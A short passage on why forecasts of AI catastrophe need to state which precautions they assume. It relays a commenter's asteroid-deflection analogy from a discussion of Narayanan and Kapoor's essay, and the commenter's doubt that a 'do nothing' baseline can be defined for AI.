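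A forecast of AI catastrophe is hard to use unless it specifies which precautions it assumes. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated the problem with asteroids. If everyone expects a space agency to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the forecast risk of an impact will be close to zero, but closing the agency for that reason would be a mistake. With asteroids, the meaning of doing nothing is at least clear. The commenter doubted that anyone could define this for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell them.
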